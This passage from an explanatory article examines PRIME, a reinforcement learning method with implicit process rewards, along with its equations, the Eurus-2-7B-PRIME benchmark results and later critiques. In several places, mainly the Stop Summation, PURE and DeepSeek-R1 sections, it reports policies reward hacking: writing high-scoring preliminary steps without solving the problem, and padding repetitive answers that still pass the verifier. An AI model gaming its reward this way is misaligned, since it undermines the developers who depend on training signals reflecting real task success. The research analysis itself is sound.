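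A more basic criticism is that the log-ratio itself generalizes poorly to new wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same language models, with the same data and the same loss. In one experiment, both kinds learned perfectly to prefer four hand-written expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the ordinary models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit one scores the particular tokens, and making one wording more probable can make another wording with the same meaning less probable.

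The weakness was milder in realistic tests. With mathematics data, the two kinds did about equally well on new examples from the same dataset. The implicit models did worse on differently worded mathematics, but as well or better on other subjects, such as code. Razin and colleagues also rejected one popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit model must learn to write good answers to judge them. They trained one to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. It was right 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce any such routes itself.

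All these experiments scored whole responses, so they don't show how well token rewards work. They also used reward models that stayed fixed after training, whereas PRIME keeps retraining its PRM on the policy's latest answers. Because those answers use the policy's current wording, this weakness should matter less in PRIME.

### One round of PRIME

Yuan and Cui's blog post on PRIME says the implicit PRM is most useful in online reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues initialize the policy, the PRM and the reference model from the same SFT model. In each round, the policy generates four rollouts per problem, and the outcome verifier grades them.

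PRIME then drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, comparing their outcomes gives no signal. The filter also helps supply the PRM with both right and wrong answers to the same problem. In the earlier experiments, balancing the data this way raised the cross-entropy PRM's best-of-N average from 48.4 to 49.0.

Next, the PRM and the reference model each read the remaining rollouts once, which gives a reward for every token. Only then does the PRM learn from the verifier's marks, through the cross-entropy loss

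$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_o \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) + (1 - r_o)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)\big],$$

where $r_o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r_\phi(y)$ is the sum of the token rewards. The policy therefore trains on rewards from the PRM as it was before the update. Cui and colleagues tried scoring the rollouts again afterwards, which made the PRM more accurate but hardly changed the policy's results.

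The PRM can start as a copy of the SFT model because it is itself a language model. An ordinary reward model starts with an untrained scoring layer, so it must be trained before its scores are useful. The PRM and the reference model begin with identical probabilities, so every ratio is 1 and every token reward is zero. The first round is therefore plain RLOO on the verifier's scores, and token rewards become nonzero as the PRM learns. Starting from the SFT model removes a training stage, and in the group's runs it also worked better than starting from EurusPRM.

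The advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$ has an outcome part and a process part. With $K$ rollouts per problem,

$$A_t^i = \underbrace{r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)}_{\text{outcome}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \gamma^{\,s-t}\big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - b_i\big]}_{\text{process}}, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{r_\phi(y^j)}{|y^j|}.$$

The outcome part is computed as in RLOO and is the same for every token. For the process part, PRIME subtracts $b_i$, the average token reward in the other rollouts, from each token's reward, then adds up the results from token $t$ to the end, with an optional discount $\gamma$ for later tokens. The paper's text describes this averaging, but its RLOO formula leaves out the division by length, which its formula for another algorithm, GRPO, includes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* points out that PRIME with RLOO,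 unlike GRPO, doesn't divide the result by a standard deviation.

This example uses the rollout that ends at 12.3 children and ignores $b_i$ and the discount. The outcome part is −2/3 at every token. If the correct opening earns +0.02 in total, the mistaken plus sign −0.069, and the rest −0.011, then the process part is −0.06 at the first token, −0.08 at the plus sign and −0.011 just after it. The mistake gets the largest penalty, as it should, but the penalty at the first token is three quarters as large because it includes the rewards of all later tokens. With rewards this small, the outcome part is also much larger than the process part.

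Finally, the policy learns from these advantages through the clipped loss of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a common choice, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 1.2 times as probable, and one with a negative advantage stops once it has fallen to 0.8 times. PRIME needs a limit of this kind because it makes four gradient steps per round, and after the first of them the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts.

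### The reward-shaping claim

Adding a reward can change what a policy learns to do, but Cui and colleagues argue that PRIME's token reward does not, because it is a case of potential-based reward shaping. In this technique, each state has a number called its potential, and the reward for each step is the change in potential. By a 1999 theorem, such rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. PRIME's token reward is a change in potential, with $q_t$ as the potential and no discount.

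The theorem has a condition, though, and some algebra that is not in the paper shows that PRIME doesn't meet it. Leave out $b_i$ and set $\gamma$ to 1. The token rewards from $t$ onward then cancel in pairs, and what remains is

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} r_\phi(y_s) = r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1},$$

the learned score of the whole answer minus the value of the part before token $t$. Over a complete answer, the extra reward is $r_\phi(y)$, since $q_0$ is zero. For a task that ends, the standard guarantee requires the final potential to be zero, so that every complete answer gets the same total extra reward. In PRIME the final potential is the PRM's score, which differs from answer to answer. The policy is really maximising $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$.

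Suppose the PRM gives the sound classroom solution 0.03 and the one with the nonsense about the teacher 0.05. The verifier marks both correct, so the best policy under the combined reward would always write the second one. A wrong answer could get the highest combined reward only if its learned score were more than 1 point above every right answer's. The claim does hold if the PRM scores all right answers equally and no wrong answer higher, but such a PRM would add nothing to the verifier's ranking of complete answers.

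The term $q_{t-1}$ depends only on what came before token $t$, so subtracting it leaves the average policy gradient unchanged and can only affect its noise. On average, then, this simplified PRIME trains the policy toward the same goal as an outcome reward model that gives the same learned score to the whole answer, with the verifier's reward added in both cases. Token rewards can still make learning faster by reducing noise.

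Cui and colleagues also tried using the implicit PRM only as a baseline, with an advantage of $r_o(y) - q_{t-1}$, which is what proper shaping with a final potential of zero would give. This version did clearly worse than using the PRM for rewards. The two differ only by $r_\phi(y)$, the term that breaks the guarantee, so the gain over the baseline-only version came from that term.

The full algorithm also departs from shaping by subtracting $b_i$ once for every remaining token. A longer answer therefore loses more if the other rollouts' average token reward is positive, and gains if it is negative. This also affects the paper's argument about errors in the PRM's scores. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so the PRM can't give high scores to all right answers. For example, if the reference model solves a problem half the time, its right answers can average at most 0.035 when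 $\beta$ is 0.05. Cui and colleagues treat the resulting error as a constant for each problem, which cancels when PRIME compares rollouts. But because the baseline is a per-token average, the error cancels over a whole answer only if the rollouts have suitably matched lengths.

Without a discount, errors in the middle of an implicit PRM's sum cancel in pairs, leaving only those in the final score and in the value of the earlier part. This weakens the earlier objection that summed rewards amplify a PRM's errors. Retraining limits the damage from a wrong final score. If the policy produces a wrong answer that the PRM scores highly, the verifier marks it wrong and the PRM learns to score it lower. Retraining doesn't correct the score of the solution with the nonsense about the teacher, because the verifier marks that solution right.

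## What Eurus-2-7B-PRIME achieved and how the work was received

The group's main test of PRIME started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. SFT on 230,000 examples brought it to an average of 28.8% on seven benchmarks, and reinforcement learning on about 150,000 problems raised that to 43.9%. Plain RLOO with only the outcome verifier also improved the model a lot, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on token rewards.

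### The recipe

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT solutions, which cover mathematics, programming and biomedicine. It was instructed to label every step with one of seven actions, such as ASSESS, VERIFY or PIVOT (change strategy). Cui and colleagues saved most of the problems with known answers for reinforcement learning, where the verifier needs those answers.

For that stage they collected 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems. They dropped proofs and questions with diagrams, and rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce an answer. Larger Qwen models then attempted each problem five times, and the group kept only the problems where the attempts agreed with each other and with the listed answer.

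The main run lasted 592 steps, each with four rollouts for each of 256 problems. At the reported 680 seconds per step on eight A800 GPUs, it would have taken a little under five days. The reward for a program was the fraction of tests it passed. The group used no penalty for moving away from the reference model and relied on retraining the PRM to prevent reward hacking.

The scores below come from the September 2025 revision of the paper. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, Minerva Math has university-level science and mathematics questions, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from recent programming contests.

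| Percentage solved | After SFT | RLOO, 240 steps | PRIME, 240 steps | PRIME, 592 steps | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 34.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 11.7 |
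| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 34.6 |

The averages are from the paper, except for RLOO's, which is corrected from 36.9 to 38.1, the average of its seven scores. The correction reduces PRIME's lead over RLOO at 240 steps from 4.1 points to 2.9.

### The headline claims

Eurus-2-7B-PRIME outscores Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on six benchmarks and trails slightly on MATH-500, although according to the abstract it is ahead on all seven. About 60% of its overall lead comes from the two programming tests, a weak point for the Qwen model, which Alibaba tuned for mathematics. On the five mathematics tests, Eurus averages 48.9% and Qwen 43.8%. More than half of that gap comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Eurus solved eight of them (26.7%) and Qwen solved four (13.3%).

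Cui and colleagues also sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem, which gives a steadier estimate. By that measure the final model solves 24.2%.

In the launch blog post, Cui, Yuan and colleagues say they needed only a tenth of Qwen's data. This is true of supervised fine-tuning, for which they used 230,000 examples and Alibaba used 2.5 million. Alibaba also used 618,000 examples to train a reward model, and PRIME needs none. But PRIME used more than twice as many reinforcement learning problems, 150,000 compared with 66,000. It sampled fewer answers to each, so its total of 600,000 rollouts is well below Alibaba's 2.1 million.

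### What the token rewards added

The comparison with RLOO is more informative about PRIME itself because both runs started from the same SFT model. At 240 steps, the two tie on AIME with one attempt. With 16 samples, PRIME leads by 17.3% to 15.4% on AIME and by 49.2% to 43.8% on AMC. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME still led by 3.7% when they continued both runs to 800 steps, and by about 4.4% with 16 rollouts per problem instead of four.

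They also describe a 6.9% improvement on difficult mathematics problems, but that figure is the gain in reward on the training problems. PRIME reached RLOO's final training reward in 40% of the steps. Each PRIME step took longer, 680.3 seconds against 530.7, mostly because of the PRM update. The paper reports the extra time as 24%, but these figures give 28%. Even so, PRIME reached the same training reward in about half the time.

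The token rewards also helped with three other reinforcement learning algorithms. REINFORCE uses no baseline, GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem and rescales the differences, and PPO, as used here, trains a separate value model to predict the reward.

| Average after 240 steps | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME's token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
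| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

All four algorithms improved with token rewards, so the RLOO result was probably not luck. But RLOO without token rewards did slightly better than REINFORCE or GRPO with them, so the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the rewards. The paper gives one result per setting and doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so a difference of under two points could easily be noise.

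The same caution applies to using the implicit PRM only as a baseline. That version averaged 36.6, against 37.8 for REINFORCE with the PRM as a reward. Using the PRM as a reward had a clear advantage during training but a small one on the tests.

The evidence for retraining the PRM is better. Cui and colleagues froze EurusPRM, which they had trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions, and checked how often it scored a correct rollout above an incorrect one. Its accuracy started high and fell steadily as the policy changed. PRMs that they kept training on the policy's rollouts became more accurate, and the policies trained with them did better.

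A larger PRM didn't help. With a 7B policy, PRMs of 3B, 7B and 14B parameters gave average scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8. If the token rewards worked by judging reasoning well, one might expect the largest PRM to give the best rewards. Perhaps it matters more that the PRM starts from the same model as the policy.

The group also compared PRIME with VinePPO, which estimates the value of a partial solution by sampling continuations, much as Math-Shepherd does. They trained a 1.1B model with each method for 96 steps. PRIME's advantage was almost entirely in training time, which was 1.22 hours compared with 13.94 for VinePPO. The models scored 18.8% with PRIME and 18.4% with VinePPO.

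### Starting without SFT

Cui and colleagues also applied PRIME directly to base models. The 7B model overtook Qwen's instruction-tuned version on mathematics within 32 steps, and a 32B model did so within 16. But progress stalled after about 50 steps. They suggest this may be because the answers became less varied.

Cui and several co-authors took up this problem in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They found that scores followed a simple curve,

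$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is the score, $H$ the entropy, and $a$ and $b$ constants fitted to each run. A policy in effect trades entropy for reward, and once $H$ reaches zero the score can't rise above $b - a$. Their remedy was to restrain updates on the small share of tokens that reduce entropy most.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the case against PRMs

PRIME appeared just as the best-known reasoning work was moving away from process rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning with rule-based checks of the final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. They argue that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or tell whether it is correct, that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more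 resources and complicates the pipeline. They found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in training.

Cui and colleagues posted their paper two weeks later, on 3 February. They cite these conclusions as the obstacles that PRIME removes by scoring tokens instead of steps and retraining its PRM on outcome labels alone. PRIME still takes 28% more time per training step, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the gain over outcome rewards.

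DeepSeek's results also made competition among 7B models look less important. Guo and colleagues trained small models by SFT on R1's solutions, with no reinforcement learning. Their 7B model started from the same base model as Eurus-2-7B-PRIME and solved 55.5% of AIME 2024, more than double PRIME's 24.2%. The comparison isn't equal because their model writes far longer answers, but training a small model on a stronger model's solutions helped much more than token rewards did.

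### INTELLECT-MATH

The American company Prime Intellect had reached a similar conclusion using PRIME itself. Its blog post *Distributed Training in the Inference-Time-Compute Paradigm* (2025), published the day after R1's release, describes INTELLECT-MATH, another 7B model built on Qwen's mathematics model. The company kept the PRIME setup and its reinforcement learning data but replaced the SFT examples. It generated new solutions with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and kept correct and sufficiently short ones for 733,000 questions.

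INTELLECT-MATH matched Eurus-2-7B-PRIME after 47 reinforcement learning steps instead of 592, and later beat it on several benchmarks. Prime Intellect says this took a tenth of the GPU hours, but the comparison seems to leave out generating the new SFT data. A second team was therefore able to train a strong model with PRIME, but it reported no run with outcome rewards only, so we can't tell from this result whether the token rewards helped.

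INTELLECT-MATH's answers grew shorter during reinforcement learning, whereas R1's had grown longer. Its SFT model had tended to produce endless self-questioning, which reinforcement learning reduced. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the difference from R1 came from PRIME, the SFT data or something else.

The company's prime-rl software, a general framework for reinforcement learning, is separate from the PRIME-RL organisation that hosts the Tsinghua group's code.

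### Re-evaluation

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (April 2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested many reasoning models under the same rules. They had found that changing only the random seed could move scores on small tests by 5 to 15 points, so they averaged ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on the other tests.

| Percentage solved | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | Oat-Zero-7B |
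|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 28.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 63.0 | 66.2 |
| MATH-500 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 79.4 |
| Minerva Math | 17.3 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.0 | 41.3 | 43.9 | 43.8 |

When another group tested Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, its scores were close to those in the PRIME paper on three of the four tests that both groups used, but its AIME 2024 score was 17.8% instead of 26.7%. Qwen's instruction-tuned model scored higher than in the PRIME paper on all four. Together, these differences reduced Eurus's average lead over the Qwen model from about 4.6 points to 1.1.

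Oat-Zero's developers trained the same base model with outcome rewards only and without SFT. Oat-Zero averages 43.4% over the six tests, compared with 42.7% for Eurus. The two models differ in data and training length, so this isn't a controlled test of token rewards, but it shows that a 7B model could reach this level without them.

However, Hochlehnert and colleagues wrongly list Eurus as an SFT model based on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and count it among the evidence that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. They limited models based on Qwen2.5-Math to 4,096 tokens and allowed others 32,768, so the error may also have given Eurus the wrong limit and affected its scores.

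### What had the base model already learned?

Two other papers from 2025 questioned results on Qwen2.5-Math more generally. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the 7B base model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, which strongly suggests that its training data included the test questions. It did this for none of the tested problems that were published after its release.

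In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards, so Qwen's gain probably depended on what it had already learned. Reinforcement learning can bring out abilities that a base model already has, even when the reward carries no information.

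This makes the rapid progress of PRIME's base-model runs less impressive. Overtaking an instruction-tuned model in 32 steps may have been due more to Qwen2.5-Math than to the reward. The comparison between PRIME and RLOO is more reliable, since both runs started from the same model and any contamination should help both. But nearly all of the group's experiments used Qwen models. The comparison with VinePPO is an exception, but it doesn't isolate the effect of token rewards, because VinePPO not only uses outcome rewards alone but also calculates advantages differently from PRIME.

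The AIME 2025 results are somewhat reassuring, because the contest took place after both Qwen2.5-Math and Eurus-2-7B-PRIME were released. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 14.0% for Eurus and 8.7% for the base model. The gap is less than two problems out of 30, but it is averaged over ten runs. Eurus also scored only 3.8 points lower on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while Oat-Zero scored 19 points lower.

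### Should process rewards be added up?

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame reward hacking on the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. In a wrong solution to the classroom problem, restating the question might earn 0.8, planning an equation 0.7, adding the 8 −0.9, and dividing by 7 0.1. The first step's total is +0.7, so training makes that step more likely even though the solution fails. In their experiments, the policy learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without ever solving the problem.

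Their method, PURE, credits a step with the lowest reward from that point on. In the example, the first three steps all get −0.9 and the last gets 0. With an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels, summing the rewards made training collapse almost immediately. Taking the minimum matched the performance of training on verified outcomes in 30% of the training steps. The best model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with the PRM and verified answers for a tenth of the problems, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests.

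PRIME also sums its rewards but did not collapse, perhaps because intermediate errors largely cancel and because its PRM keeps learning, while PURE's stays fixed. Cheng and colleagues instead criticize implicit PRMs for still relying heavily on verified answers, as PRIME does.

PURE also found that some long, repetitive responses happened to end with the correct answer and so passed the verifier, and that training on them could ruin the policy within five gradient steps. An implicit PRM trained on the same outcome labels would learn to favour such responses too.

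### Agents and later work

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, which act in an environment over many turns. Its method, iStar, gives one reward to each action, such as a click in a simulated online shop. iStar trains the PRM with a DPO-style loss on pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task, using the policy from just before the update as the reference model. Cui and colleagues had tried a similar moving reference in PRIME and found it worked about as well as a fixed one.

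The iStar researchers used PRIME as a baseline but described it as suitable only for tasks with binary outcomes. That is slightly too strict, because PRIME's programming rewards are fractions and its cross-entropy loss accepts any value from 0 to 1. Pairwise training is still more flexible, because it needs only a ranking of two attempts.

Cui and Ding later worked on P1, a family of physics models trained by reinforcement learning and published in November 2025. The largest model reached gold-medal level on the theory problems of that year's International Physics Olympiad.

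Outcome rewards remain the usual choice where a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the standard reasons and adds that R1 would not have learned to correct itself if step rewards had tightly constrained its reasoning. This is a reasonable worry about a PRM that penalises every wrong step, since a model has to make a mistake before it can correct one. It applies less clearly to PRIME, whose PRM is trained without step labels and could learn to reward a correction that leads to the right answer.
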